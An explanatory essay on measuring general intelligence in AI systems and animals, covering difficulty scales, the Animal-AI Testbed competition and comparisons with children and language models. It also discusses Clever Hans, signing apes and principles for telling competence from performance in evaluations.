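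One option is to define difficulty by the resources that a solution needs. For the letter series, the researchers used Levin's *Kt*, which is the lowest total of program length and the logarithm of running time among all programs that solve the problem. This measure doesn't depend on who takes the test, and it predicted human results fairly well. The 48 people had an average normalised generality of 0.45, so they tended to fail more often on series with a higher *Kt*.

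One argument for why generality might evolve is also based on resources. If all tasks were equally common and equally rewarding, an animal with a limited brain would gain most by mastering every task that needs few resources before any that needs many, which would make it fully general. But real tasks differ in both respects, so a bird that lives on stored food may gain more from one memory that needs many resources than from ten skills that need few.

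Hernández-Orallo's 2018 notes add a reason for a general agent to learn. If difficulty is the length of the shortest solution in bits, there are about 2^h possible solutions of difficulty *h*. If the solutions have nothing in common, storing all of them up to difficulty 10 takes about 18,000 bits, up to difficulty 20 about 40 million, and up to difficulty 30 about 62 billion. An agent that works out solutions when it needs them doesn't have to store them all, but it needs time and data to learn.

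Difficulty measured in resources depends on which resources the tester chooses to count, and on what machine. Multiplying two twenty-digit numbers takes a short program and very little time on a computer, but few people can do it in their heads. Recognising a friend's face is easy for most people but harder for a computer. Switching computers affects this measure less than it affects universal intelligence, because it shifts difficulties by at most a fixed amount rather than multiplying weights. Hernández-Orallo still concedes that two reference computers might give very different scores. Even a change of scale that keeps the tasks in the same order, such as taking logarithms, changes an agent's capability.

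The other option is to call a task hard if many subjects fail it. This works for any test that enough subjects have taken, but it makes an agent's generality depend on the rest of the group. Suppose that twenty agents like A and one like C take the same test. Twenty of the 21 agents fail the tasks above 5, so those tasks count as hard, and C looks bizarre because it solves them and fails the easier ones. Someone then enters 100 more copies of C, which is easy to do with software. Now 101 of the 121 agents fail the tasks below 5, and only 20 fail the tasks above 5. The difficulty ranking has reversed, so C counts as fully general although it hasn't changed. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues raise this problem and prefer measures of difficulty based on the tasks themselves.

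A tester could avoid it by always using the same group, such as adult humans. This is reasonable if the aim is to find out whether a machine can replace a person, because an employer would expect an assistant that can prove theorems to be able to read a calendar too. It is a worse guide to how broad a machine's abilities are in their own right, because the machine would lose marks when different tasks are hard for it than for humans, just as humans would look uneven on a test based on what bats can do.

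### Eighteen scales instead of one

Several of the same researchers later stopped assigning each task a single difficulty. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, rate each question on 18 scales. Eleven are for cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five are for areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a question is and how long it takes. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a post by one of the co-authors, describes the puzzle that the work addresses, which is why AI systems could handle advanced mathematics but struggled with games such as Pokémon. On a single scale this looks like a failure on an easy task, but rating both tasks on all 18 may show that the game makes heavy demands on an ability that the mathematics hardly uses.

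Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. As a rule of thumb, a question is at level 3 if it takes a sample of about 1,000 people to be 95% sure that at least one will answer correctly, which means that roughly three people in a thousand would get it right. Each further level makes the sample ten times larger. The scales therefore define difficulty by human failure. They use no AI results, so entering 100 copies of a strange program would not change them.

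The researchers wrote a description of each level with this rule in mind, and OpenAI's GPT-4o used the descriptions to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Nobody gave the questions to 100,000 people. GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with those that five of the researchers settled on for a sample of questions.

Zhou and colleagues then draw a characteristic curve for each scale and call the area under it the model's ability, much like capability in the 2021 paper. They use only questions on which no other demand is higher, so that other demands don't interfere. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science, so it has about an even chance on a question at that level. It got 62% of the relevant questions right. If someone repeated the level 5 questions 500 times, that score would drop below 40%, but the ability would still be 4.3. According to Cambridge Judge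 Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks*, a report on the version published in Nature in April 2026, this settles some disputes about whether AI can reason, because the tests that gave contradictory answers required very different levels of the same abilities.

The best argument for these difficulties is that they predict results. For each of 15 language models, the researchers trained a simple program to predict from the ratings which questions the model would get right. Given one question that the model got right and one that it got wrong, the program gave the first a better chance about 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This fell to 81% on new tasks and 75% on new benchmarks. A language model trained to make the same predictions from the text of the questions also reached 84% in the first test, but only 69% on new benchmarks. A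 difficulty function rigged to favor one agent would be unlikely to predict this well for 15 models on unfamiliar questions.

The new method is less suited to finding agents like C. The researchers fit a smooth curve to each model's results and assume that success falls to zero by level 20, so the fitted curve always slopes downwards. A model that failed easy questions and solved hard ones would get a flatter curve, and the pattern the 2021 measure was designed to catch would be hard to see.

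One could instead measure a model's generality by comparing its 18 abilities with one another. In the supplement to the Nature version, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) note that their profiles could be used this way, but they don't propose a formula. They also acknowledge that every list of abilities reflects a culture. A model with an ability of 4 on every scale would look perfectly balanced, but only because the scales treat a legal question and a spatial puzzle as equally hard when the same proportion of people can solve them.

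## Animal cognition tests given to machines

The questions that GPT-4o rated on 18 scales are all in writing, so no jay or chimpanzee could attempt them. The Animal-AI Testbed instead recreates animal experiments in a simple video game and uses them to test AI systems. The tasks don't have to be explained in words, so in principle the same test could suit a crow, a child and a program.

### Crosby's case for tests without words

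Matthew Crosby, an AI researcher at Imperial College London who helped to build the testbed, explained the reasoning behind it in 2020. He began with Alan Turing, who in 1950 found the question "Can machines think?" too vague to discuss and replaced it with a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to tell which is which. Crosby calls this a weak operationalisation, meaning a measurable stand-in that will sometimes be wrong but gives researchers something to aim at.

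He sets five conditions for a good stand-in. Passing should require abilities relevant to thinking, and the test should cover many of them. Most creatures we already accept as thinkers should be able to pass. The content should be unpredictable, because engineers who know the questions can build a machine that answers only those. And researchers should be able to start work on some of the problems now.

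Turing's game only partly meets these conditions. Its relevance and variety depend on what the judge asks, and it excludes every thinker that can't use language. Crosby also thinks it led researchers to start with language and abstract reasoning, while the thinking we know about, in animals, grew out of sensing, moving and predicting what will happen next. He proposes starting with those abilities instead.

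Crosby accepts the objection that some thoughts need language, but points out that Turing asked whether machines can think at all, so thinking about physical surroundings would be enough for a yes. That is a fair answer to Turing's question but less useful for defining AGI, as Crosby also accepts. He denies that he is offering a test of general intelligence, and considers it unclear whether the route to AGI runs through these tasks. He and the testbed's other designers are more ambitious in *The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition* (Crosby, Beyret and colleagues, 2020), where they call such tasks a natural stepping stone towards human-like general intelligence.

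### The arena and its ten levels

*The Animal-AI Environment* (Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019) describes a fenced square arena 40 units across. The agent is a ball one unit wide. It can move forwards or backwards and turn left or right six degrees at a time. It sees the arena from its own position and senses its own speed.

Green and yellow balls stand in for food. Touching either kind earns points, but a green ball ends the attempt, while a yellow one usually lets the agent continue. Touching a red ball or a red patch of floor ends the attempt in failure. The agent also loses points over time, which gives it a reason to hurry, as hunger does for an animal. Designers can recreate many laboratory experiments with walls, ramps, tunnels and blocks that the agent can push.

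The testbed has 300 tasks, each in three variants that change details such as the agent's starting position or the size of the food, for a total of 900 configurations. Voudouris, Slater and colleagues (2023) divide the tasks into ten levels of 30 in *The Animal-AI Environment*, a later paper with the same main title.

| Level | What the agent has to do |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Food retrieval | Reach food in an open arena |
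| 2. Preferences | Choose the better reward, sometimes by waiting for it |
| 3. Static obstacles | Get round or over walls, ramps and tunnels, some of them transparent |
| 4. Avoidance | Reach food without touching dangerous areas |
| 5. Spatial reasoning and support | Infer where food is from where it isn't, or knock it off a ledge |
| 6. Generalisation | Repeat earlier kinds of task with walls and floors in new colours |
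| 7. Internal modelling | Repeat earlier kinds of task while the lights go off at intervals |
| 8. Object permanence and working memory | Find food that has moved out of sight |
| 9. Numerosity and advanced preferences | Choose the larger of several groups of rewards |
| 10. Causal reasoning | Use blocks as tools to get food that is out of reach |

According to Beyret and colleagues, nematode worms could solve some of the easier tasks, while only animals such as crows and chimpanzees have solved the most complex ones. No single species has attempted all of the tasks.

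### A hidden ball and a trap

One object permanence task starts with a green ball in the middle of a red area, where the agent can see it but can't safely go. The lights go out, and the ball rolls out of the red area and behind a wall on the left. An agent that just steers towards anything green can no longer see a target. Unless it gets lucky, an agent has to act as though the ball still exists and search a place that could be hiding it. An agent that tends to wander left could find the ball by chance, so a single success is weak evidence of object permanence.

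The other example comes from trap-tube experiments, in which an animal has to push food out of a tube and loses it down a trap if it pushes the wrong way. In the arena version, the agent can push either of two grey blocks. The block on the right would knock the green ball into a red area, and the block on the left wouldn't. Because both blocks are grey, the rule "approach green, avoid red" doesn't determine which one to push, so the agent has to predict what each push would do to the ball.

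### The 2019 competition

In 2019 the designers ran a competition, the Animal-AI Olympics, in which 60 teams worked on agents for four months. The teams had the arena and all its objects, could build their own practice tasks, and knew roughly which abilities the test would cover, but they never saw the test tasks. When a team submitted an agent to a private server, the team learned only how many tests the agent had passed.

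An experiment by Beyret and colleagues shows why the secrecy mattered. They trained one agent on mazes laid out in a two-by-two grid and another on arenas with a growing number of randomly placed walls. The first solved 99% of new two-by-two mazes, 78% of three-by-three mazes, 55% of irregular ones and 41% of circular ones. The second solved only 64% of the two-by-two mazes, but came within two percentage points of the first on the irregular and circular ones. Testing on two-by-two mazes alone would have made the first agent seem much better than the second at mazes in general.

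The competition paper sorts the tasks into twelve kinds instead of ten levels. The table shows the percentage of tests passed for nine of these kinds. The baseline is a simple hand-coded agent that compares the colours on the left and right of its view, then moves towards food and away from danger. The average covers only entries that beat the baseline overall, and the best scores in different rows may come from different entries.

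| Kind of task | Baseline | Average entry | Best entry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Introductory | 56.7 | 61.0 | 75.6 |
| Choice between two visible paths | 72.5 | 76.3 | 88.4 |
| Detours | 0.0 | 17.5 | 31.1 |
| Mazes with several arms | 7.4 | 30.5 | 51.9 |
| Finding food by elimination | 0.0 | 14.3 | 25.9 |
| Support and gravity | 40.7 | 30.6 | 44.4 |
| Object permanence | 0.0 | 8.0 | 25.6 |
| Numerosity | 41.1 | 40.7 | 50.0 |
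| Tool use | 0.8 | 3.4 | 9.5 |

The baseline passed about 28% of the 900 configurations and the top entries about 40%, which suggests that much of the top entries' success required little more than moving towards the right colours. The top entries did learn to get round some obstacles, which the baseline couldn't do. No entry passed more than 12 of the 126 tool-use tests.

The average entry did worse than the baseline on the support and gravity tests because many agents had trained with food on the ground and didn't recognise it in the top half of their view. A tester who saw only the scores might have attributed them to a poor understanding of gravity.

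An entry called Trrrrr won, and one called ironbar came second. Trrrrr's developer had given it a small reward for gaining height, so it sought out ramps. Crosby and colleagues also compared each entry's average score with how much its scores varied between kinds of task, and only these two fell on the general side of their dividing line. However, low variation is an unreliable sign of generality when the tasks differ in difficulty, as these do.

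### Children in the arena

Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment*, turned 40 of the tasks, four from each level, into an online game for children aged 6 to 10. The children watched a two-minute video, practised the controls and had twice as long as the AI systems for each task, to allow for slower reactions. Fifty-nine children finished all 40 tasks. The researchers excluded seven who had done badly on the first level, some of whom may have had a browser crash, and analysed the other 52. Applying the same rule to the AI systems entered in the competition left 30.

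The children earned 61% of the available points on average, and the entries earned 34%. The two best entries, ironbar and Trrrrr, each earned 49%, outscoring about a fifth of the children. The gap varied a lot by level. A randomly chosen entry would do better than a randomly chosen child about 43% of the time on preferences, but only 5% of the time on object permanence and 3% on static obstacles. The two groups didn't differ significantly on food retrieval or preferences.

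Ironbar and Trrrrr had almost the same total score but different strengths. Ironbar beat nearly all the children on food retrieval and almost none of them on generalisation. Trrrrr did somewhat better on generalisation but came at the very bottom on object permanence. It could get round a Y-shaped fence to reach food inside the Y, but failed when it was inside and the food was at the point. The entries overall also did much worse on a simple navigation task when the walls and floor were a different colour. Neither change would hinder someone who could really find a way round obstacles.

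Children's scores fell steadily from the easy levels to the hard ones, while the entries' scores showed no significant trend. Voudouris and colleagues take a steady fall as a possible sign of general ability, which fits the idea that a general agent solves easier tasks before harder ones. But every child played the levels in the same order, so some of the fall could have come from boredom or tiredness, which don't affect programs. With only ten levels, the analysis could also have missed a real trend in the entries' scores.

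Three levels were hard for the children too: object permanence and working memory, numerosity and advanced preferences, and causal reasoning. On one task, in which food rolls out of a red area and behind a barrier, the average child did badly but ironbar succeeded. At least six children solved each of the 40 tasks, so all of them were possible, but Beyret and colleagues were too optimistic in estimating human performance at close to 100%.

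The game may also have tested skill with the controls. The researchers found no clear effect of age and suggest that experience with video games explains more of the differences between children than age does. However, their published averages by age need checking, because those for ages 6 and 8 are identical and those for ages 7 and 10 are nearly identical.

### Agents that trained on the test

After the competition, the designers released all 900 configurations, so later agents could practise on them. In the 2023 paper, Voudouris and colleagues tested four more agents and worked out where each would have placed among 64.

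| Agent | How it works | Place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dreamer-v3 | Learns a model of its surroundings and uses it to choose actions | 25th |
| Heuristic agent | Follows hand-written rules for approaching food | 27th |
| Random agent | Chooses actions at random | 60th |
| PPO | Learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards | 61st |

Dreamer-v3 and PPO had trained for 25 million steps on one variant of every task, an advantage no competition entrant had. PPO still finished below the agent that moved at random.

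The learning method alone can't explain this, because Trrrrr and ironbar, which finished first and second, also used customised versions of PPO, much the same method as the agent that finished 61st. Trrrrr had trained for 70 million steps and ironbar for 20 million, both on practice tasks that their developers had designed. Beyret and colleagues had warned in 2019 that results in the arena depend on the algorithm and the training together. A low score for one PPO agent is therefore weak evidence of what PPO can learn.

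### Language models in the arena

Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024), in *A Little Less Conversation, a Little More Action, Please*, gave the same 40 tasks to three language models that can also process images: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model attempted each task three times, for 120 attempts per model and 12 per level. The models controlled the agent with short written commands to move a certain distance or turn by a certain angle, and could write down their reasoning first. After each command they received a new picture.

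The models passed some tasks on the first two levels and a few on levels 5, 6 and 8. On the later levels they scored close to zero. The children did better on every level, and no model did better than the ten best competition entries. On four levels the models and those entries were about equal, but only because both passed so few tasks.

In a second experiment, the researchers added a worked example with pictures, roughly equivalent to the children's video, and repeated the first three levels. The example made no consistent difference. GPT-4o improved on levels 2 and 3, Gemini got worse on both, and Claude got slightly worse on level 1 and better on level 2.

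It's hard to tell how much of this was due to poor physical reasoning. A model that turned all the way round got only one picture, at the end of the turn, so it could miss food it had turned past. Models often lined up almost correctly with a ball and then rolled past it. To save money, the researchers limited each attempt to 30 commands and made the models start every task afresh, whereas the children could learn from one task to the next. But the models' instructions helped them by explaining which objects were dangerous, warning that food might be behind them, and telling them to use what they had learned about the arena if the lights went out.

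Mecattaf and colleagues suggest training models on simple navigation first, so that the harder tasks test reasoning more than steering. All three models date from mid-2024, so their scores don't support conclusions about models from late 2026.

### The embodied Turing test

The arena's agent has no limbs and can't pick anything up. In *Articulated Animal AI*, Lucas and Prémont-Schwarz (2024) object that this rules out tests of abilities that depend on movement. In their version, a four-legged agent with eight joints has to learn to walk before it can fetch anything. They also add a level on rough ground. They report no results from any agent in the new arena.

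In 2023, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, proposed a broader test, the "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal should move through the world and act on it as skilfully as the real one. The test depends on the species, so an artificial beaver might have to build a dam and an artificial squirrel might have to jump between trees. The researchers' argument is close to Crosby's. The abilities that animals share evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and language arrived very late, so they expect that a machine with an animal's physical skills would be much of the way to human intelligence.

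If passing the beaver's test were enough to count as general, a machine that built dams as well as a beaver and could do nothing else would qualify, though it would be as specialised as Deep Blue. Bostrom and Yudkowsky used the beaver's dam as their standard example of a narrow skill. Zador and colleagues do want flexible behaviour, and a real beaver copes with streams it has never seen. But to show breadth, a machine would have to pass the tests of many species or learn something that the species it is modelled on never learns.

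### Squirrels and ghosts

Richard Sutton and Andrej Karpathy disagreed in 2025 about whether animals are the right model for AI. In September, Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the study of how agents learn from rewards), argued on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that understanding a squirrel's mind would give us most of what we need to understand a human one, with language as a thin layer on top. He objected that language models learn to imitate what people write, whereas an animal acts, sees what happens and adjusts throughout its life.

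Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, replied in an essay a few days later that language models are a different kind of thing from animals. He called them ghosts, because they come from documents people have left behind. He also doubted that animals learn from scratch, as Sutton's picture suggests. A zebra can run soon after birth, which it could hardly have learned by trial and error, so evolution must have supplied most of the skill. Training on human text is a crude substitute for that inheritance. Karpathy thought that AI might still borrow more from animals, but that the two could stay as different as aeroplanes and birds.

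The disagreement affects how much a failure in the arena matters. If Sutton is right, a system that can't find a ball behind a wall lacks the foundation for everything else. If Karpathy is right, the system may have acquired its abilities in a different order, and the failure matters no more than any other gap in them. The 2024 results fit Karpathy's description somewhat better, since the same models that got lost in the arena could write code and solve math problems. But Sutton could reply that those abilities are borrowed from people and will fail in situations that nobody has written about.

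### What a pass would show

An agent that passed all 900 configurations without having seen them would have broad spatial and physical abilities. It could plan a route, remember where it had been, keep track of hidden things, compare quantities and choose a tool. Crosby thinks it would be hard to deny that such an agent was thinking. That argument depends on the tasks being new to the agent, but the tasks are now public, so developers can train on all of them. The designers planned a new set of hidden tasks for this reason.

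Even hidden tasks would not test cooperation, communication or learning from others, because the arena contains only one agent. The toddlers tested by Herrmann and colleagues were furthest ahead of chimpanzees in these areas. An agent could therefore pass the whole testbed without the ability to take part in a culture, which may explain much of the breadth of human abilities.

The testbed also doesn't require learning during the test. The agent could have met every object in training, and each attempt lasts a limited number of steps. This makes it a good test of whether an agent understands familiar objects well enough to use them in unfamiliar situations, but a poor test of whether it can learn something new. Beyret and colleagues left social tasks and tasks that require learning during the test for later versions, because they considered the first set hard enough for the AI of 2019.

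## Clever Hans and the dogs: what a passed or failed test shows

An agent in the Animal-AI arena might find a hidden ball because it happened to drift the right way, or miss one because it turned too far. Psychologists distinguish performance, which is what a subject does on a test, from competence, which is the ability it has. Anyone who defines AGI by a list of abilities has to infer competence from performance. Researchers who study animals have made this inference wrongly, crediting the horse Clever Hans with arithmetic he couldn't do and perhaps underestimating dogs because a container distracted them.

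### The horse that tapped

By 1904, many people in Germany believed that a horse called Clever Hans could do sums, read, tell the time and name musical notes. He answered by tapping a hoof. He could perform without his owner, Wilhelm von Osten, and a group that included the psychologist Carl Stumpf had looked for tricks and found none.

In *Clever Hans*, Oskar Pfungst describes the experiments that explained the horse's success. He alternated questions that the questioner could answer with questions that nobody present could answer. For sums, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans had heard both. They then repeated the sum after telling each other the numbers.

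| Task | Questioner knew the answer | Questioner didn't know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading a numeral | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a named word in a row of cards | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |

Tiredness or a bad mood can't explain the difference, because the two kinds of question alternated. Hans also got 4 of 14 calendar questions right when the questioner didn't know the answers, but his keeper was there and knew those four. When Pfungst asked about more distant dates, the keeper didn't know the answers and Hans failed.

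Pfungst next put large blinders on the horse. Hans got 89% of answers right when he could still see the questioner and 6% when he couldn't. He wore the blinders in both cases, so discomfort doesn't explain the difference. An earlier attempt with smaller blinders shows how easily a weak control can mislead. In 39 of the 108 trials, nobody could tell whether Hans had peeked, and he got 72% of those right. If Pfungst had counted them as trials in which Hans couldn't see the questioner, the horse would have seemed to answer about half the questions correctly without that view.

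The cue was a movement of the head. Questioners bent slightly forward after asking a question, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they unintentionally jerked their heads up a little, and he stopped. Pfungst could make Hans tap any number by making the movements on purpose. He also tested the questioner's breathing, which some later accounts say was the cue, and found it made no difference.

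Hans passed tests of arithmetic, reading, music and the calendar with one skill, noticing small movements in people. A tester with a checklist would have ticked all four subjects and concluded that he had broad intelligence. If every test accidentally reveals its answers, a specialist can look like a generalist, and the consistent results make the mistake more convincing.

Researchers still make this mistake with animals. In *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?*, Beran (2012) complains about papers in which the experimenter sets out the choices, watches the animal choose and writes down the result, with nothing to prevent accidental cues.

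### Apes that signed

In the 1960s and 1970s, several groups tried to teach apes human language. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) retells the story as a warning to researchers who study whether AI systems scheme against their developers. Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe much like a child, and she learned to use 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". A gorilla called Koko learned more than 1,000 signs, and in 1978 her trainer, Francine Patterson, announced that language no longer belonged only to humans.

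Washoe may have invented a name for the swan, or she may have signed that she saw water and then that she saw a bird. To tell which, someone would have had to record all her combinations, including the ones that made no sense. The researchers mostly wrote down the impressive ones. They were also attached to the animals, and a positive result would have made them famous.

Herbert Terrace had hoped that his chimpanzee, Nim, would interpret for wild chimpanzees. He recorded Nim's sessions on video and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim's signs without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence" had 16 signs but only five different ones: give, orange, me, eat and you. A chimpanzee who had learned that more signing brings more oranges would produce much the same thing. Funding for the field collapsed after Terrace published his results.

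Good controls can support a claim too. A later ape called Kanzi heard pairs of spoken commands that differed in word order, as "put the ball on the hat" differs from "put the hat on the ball". According to *Evidence of Grammatical Knowledge in Apes*, the speaker was behind a one-way mirror for both commands in 17 of these pairs. Kanzi carried out both commands correctly in 11 pairs, only one command in five pairs, and neither in the remaining pair. An ape that ignored word order and guessed between the two readings would get both right in about four of the 17 pairs. This is much better evidence than the swan example, although other people in the room might still have cued him on some trials, and understanding word order is much less than having a language.

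### Dogs and the moving container

Object permanence is the understanding that things continue to exist when out of sight. In the hardest standard test, an experimenter puts a reward in a container while the subject watches, moves the container behind a screen, secretly leaves the reward there, and then shows the subject the empty container. A subject that can work out what happened should look behind the screen.

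Voudouris and colleagues use dogs as their example of a test that hid an ability. Dogs often fail when a reward is moved out of sight inside a container, which suggested that they couldn't keep track of hidden objects. But in 2014, Corsin Müller and colleagues found that using a container made dogs do worse even when they could see where the reward went. These dogs had no hidden movement to work out, so the container itself was making the task harder, probably by drawing their attention.

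*In what sense are dogs special?* (Lea and Osthaus, 2018) reports that early experimenters credited dogs, even at eight weeks old, with the highest stage of object permanence. Later experimenters thought that dogs passed by association, for example by searching near the place where the container ended up. Another group replaced the moving container with a box at each end of a beam. Dogs saw a reward go into one box, and the experimenters then rotated the beam. The dogs searched the correct box, some even after a delay.

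Researchers agree that dogs look for things that have disappeared, but they disagree about whether dogs can infer where something went when they didn't see it move. Great apes are the only animals that have clearly made this kind of inference. Müller's result weakens the evidence that dogs can't do this, but dogs would still have to pass a better test to show that they can.

### Textures and tokens

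Voudouris and colleagues compare Clever Hans with image classifiers, programs that name the object in a picture. These programs were sometimes more accurate than people on ordinary photographs but failed after changes that people couldn't see. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner describes a network that labeled a picture as a panda with 58% confidence, then as a gibbon with 99% confidence after an invisible change.

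Voudouris and colleagues, citing work from 2019, conclude that the networks relied mostly on superficial features such as texture. A program that recognises elephants by their wrinkled grey skin will do well on most photographs of elephants, but it may call a cat-shaped patch of elephant skin an elephant. Its high score would then be weak evidence that it recognises objects as people do.

The comparison with Hans is imperfect, though. Hans lost his cue when the questioner didn't know the answer, whereas the networks' features kept working on new photographs unless someone had doctored them. Buckner suggests that people may miss some of these features only because human eyesight isn't sharp enough, in which case relying on them wouldn't really be cheating.

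Voudouris and colleagues illustrate the opposite error with language models that get long sums wrong. Before a model processes text, software splits it into tokens, chunks of characters that the model treats as single symbols. Some models receive long numbers in groups of three digits, counted from the left. The table shows what happens when such a model has to add 1234567 and 890123.

| Direction of splitting | First number | Second number |
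| --- | --- | --- |
| From the left | 123, 456, 7 | 890, 123 |
| From the right | 1, 234, 567 | 890, 123 |

Splitting the numbers from the left leaves only units in the last group of the first number, but hundreds, tens and units in the last group of the second. Splitting from the right lines the groups up like columns in a written sum. In 2024, Aaditya Singh and DJ Strouse reduced this problem and found that models did much better. This is stronger evidence than the dogs' container provides, because the models went on to pass the improved test.

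Both findings concern older systems. AI has since contributed to breakthroughs in mathematics, which Mitchell discusses in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), and many models can use a calculator program for long sums. Mistakes with long sums in 2024 are therefore no reason to doubt that models can handle numbers in late 2026. Similarly, a tester would have to repeat the 2019 experiment to find out how much a current image model relies on texture.

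### Mitchell's six principles

In December 2025, Mitchell gave a talk at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, that set out six principles for avoiding both kinds of error. She wrote them up in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* and published them in AI Magazine in 2026 as *Six principles for evaluating cognitive capabilities in AI models*.

| Principle | Example |
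| --- | --- |
| Watch for your own tendency to see human traits | A monkey that seems to be smiling happily is terrified |
| Doubt every hypothesis, including your own, and run controls | Pfungst asked Hans questions that the questioner couldn't answer |
| Vary the test items | Change the order of the alphabet in a letter puzzle |
| Be curious about mechanisms | Many young children can count before they know that numbers stand for quantities |
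| Separate performance from competence | A baby who doesn't look for a covered toy may have forgotten it, or may be unable to coordinate the search |
| Study failures and accept negative results | GPT-4 made more errors when the correct answer was an unlikely piece of text, a trace of its training to predict text |

Studies of babies show how much the fifth principle can change a conclusion. The psychologist Jean Piaget thought babies lacked object permanence until about nine months, because younger ones don't search for fully hidden objects. Later researchers measured where babies looked instead. *The Effects of Visual Discriminability and Rotation Angle on 30-Month-Olds’ Search Performance* describes an experiment in which babies of three and a half months seemed to expect a hidden box to stop a rotating screen.

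Mitchell considers the second principle perhaps the most important, and illustrates it with a dispute about babies. In 2007, researchers showed babies a puppet trying to climb a hill. A second puppet pushed it up and a third pushed it down. The babies then mostly reached for the helper, which suggested that they preferred kind behaviour. In 2012, another group noticed that the climber had bounced at the top of the hill after being helped. When they made it bounce at the bottom instead, the babies preferred the puppet that pushed it down. When it bounced in both places, the babies chose each puppet equally often. The first team replied in 2015 that changes to the puppet show might have hidden the climber's goal. In 2024, a study in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

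Mitchell would like AI researchers to argue in this way more often. They should, but the dispute took 17 years, and developers replace AI models much faster than that. Controls that researchers can quickly rerun on each new model will therefore be more useful than a conclusive result about a model that nobody uses any more.

### GPT-4o puts things in order

Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply five similar principles to transitive inference, such as working out that a horse is bigger than a mouse because a horse is bigger than a dog and a dog is bigger than a mouse. Popular Science's *Humans and animals can both think logically* reports that most animals tested, from primates to insects, can make such inferences.

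In the first experiment, GPT-4o received six pairs that together ranked seven items, and had to identify the greater of two items. The items were animals in order of size, animals in reverse order, or random strings of characters.

The second experiment copied a standard procedure for animals. GPT-4o saw two words, chose one, and found out whether it was correct. Call the words A to G. Over 60 trials, GPT-4o could learn that A beats B, B beats C, and so on. The researchers then paired words that had not appeared together, such as B and F. B had been right against C and wrong against A, while F had been right against G and wrong against E, so remembering how often each word had won wouldn't help. The draft that Rane and colleagues submitted for review gives these results:

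| Materials | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| Simple questions about A and C, or B and D | 100% |
| Animals in order of size | 97% |
| Random strings | 92% |
| Animals in reverse order of size | 78% |
| Learning by trial and error, with no words for "greater" | 40% |

Guessing would give 50%. A tester would have concluded that GPT-4o had mastered transitive inference after trying only the first row, or that it couldn't do it at all after trying only the last. The 78% suggests that the model's knowledge of real animals interfered with the order it had been told.

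Rane and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o had no general ability to make these inferences. The last row supports them, but GPT-4o learned each pair within three to five trials, so it may also have failed because it treated the pairs as six separate facts rather than as a ranking. The 92% could come from real inference, but if the prompt gave the pairs in order, picking whichever string appeared earlier would also produce correct answers. Shuffling the pairs would separate these explanations. GPT-4o is now old enough that the method is more useful than the scores.

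### An idealised human

The draft compares GPT-4o with chance but gives no human scores on the same tasks. People might also make mistakes if told that a mouse was bigger than a horse, and some might not notice the ranking in the second experiment.

Buckner uses the term "anthropofabulation" for the mistake of judging animals or machines by an inflated picture of human thought, in which people are always rational and never depend on helpful surroundings. For example, experimenters have tested children on a caregiver's lap and chimpanzees behind Plexiglas with a stranger of another species, then compared the scores as if the conditions were equal.

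Buckner thinks critics of AI do something similar when they complain that neural networks need far more examples than people. AlphaGo played over 100 million games against itself, while Lee Sedol could not have played more than 50,000 in his life. But people undercount their own examples. A baby who plays with a toy for ten minutes sees 6,000 to 7,200 views of it, counting 10 to 12 images a second, roughly the rate below which people stop seeing smooth motion. Her brain may also replay those views during sleep. Buckner puts the fair total in the tens of thousands.

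That total is generous, because people learn less from thousands of nearly identical views of one toy than from thousands of different toys. It also doesn't come close to explaining a 2,000-fold difference in games of Go. His point about practice is more convincing. An adult can learn to draw an unfamiliar written character after seeing it once, but only with years of practice drawing other characters.

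Buckner's warning also applies to doctored pictures. A classifier usually has to choose a label from a fixed list, while a person can say that a picture looks like a gibbon but isn't one. In 2019, Zhou and Firestone gave people the machine's task by showing them pictures that looked meaningless, along with a list of labels. People could often guess which label a network had chosen, so the networks' answers looked less alien once people had to answer under the same rules.

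### Does it matter how an agent gets the answer?

Someone could object that only function should count, and that researchers who look for tricks are holding machines to an irrelevant standard. A calculator doesn't add the way a child does, but nobody rejects its answers for that reason. Burnell and colleagues deliberately leave mechanism out of their framework, and Buckner's point about image features also supports the objection.

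An agent's method affects how it will do in new conditions, though the objection is right that a strange method isn't a fault in itself. Hans was as good as a horse that could add only when the questioner already knew the sum, so he was no use to anyone who needed the answer.

The draft by Rane and colleagues describes chimpanzees that learned to pick the picture matching one they had just seen. They got more than 90% right, but control tests showed that they had memorised 17 rules for particular pictures. Unlike a chimpanzee that understood matching, one relying on these rules would have to guess when shown a new picture. In another study, pigeons memorised the answers when there were only 24 pictures, but switched to a general rule when there were up to 768. A tester can't assume that a task always measures the same ability, even in one species.

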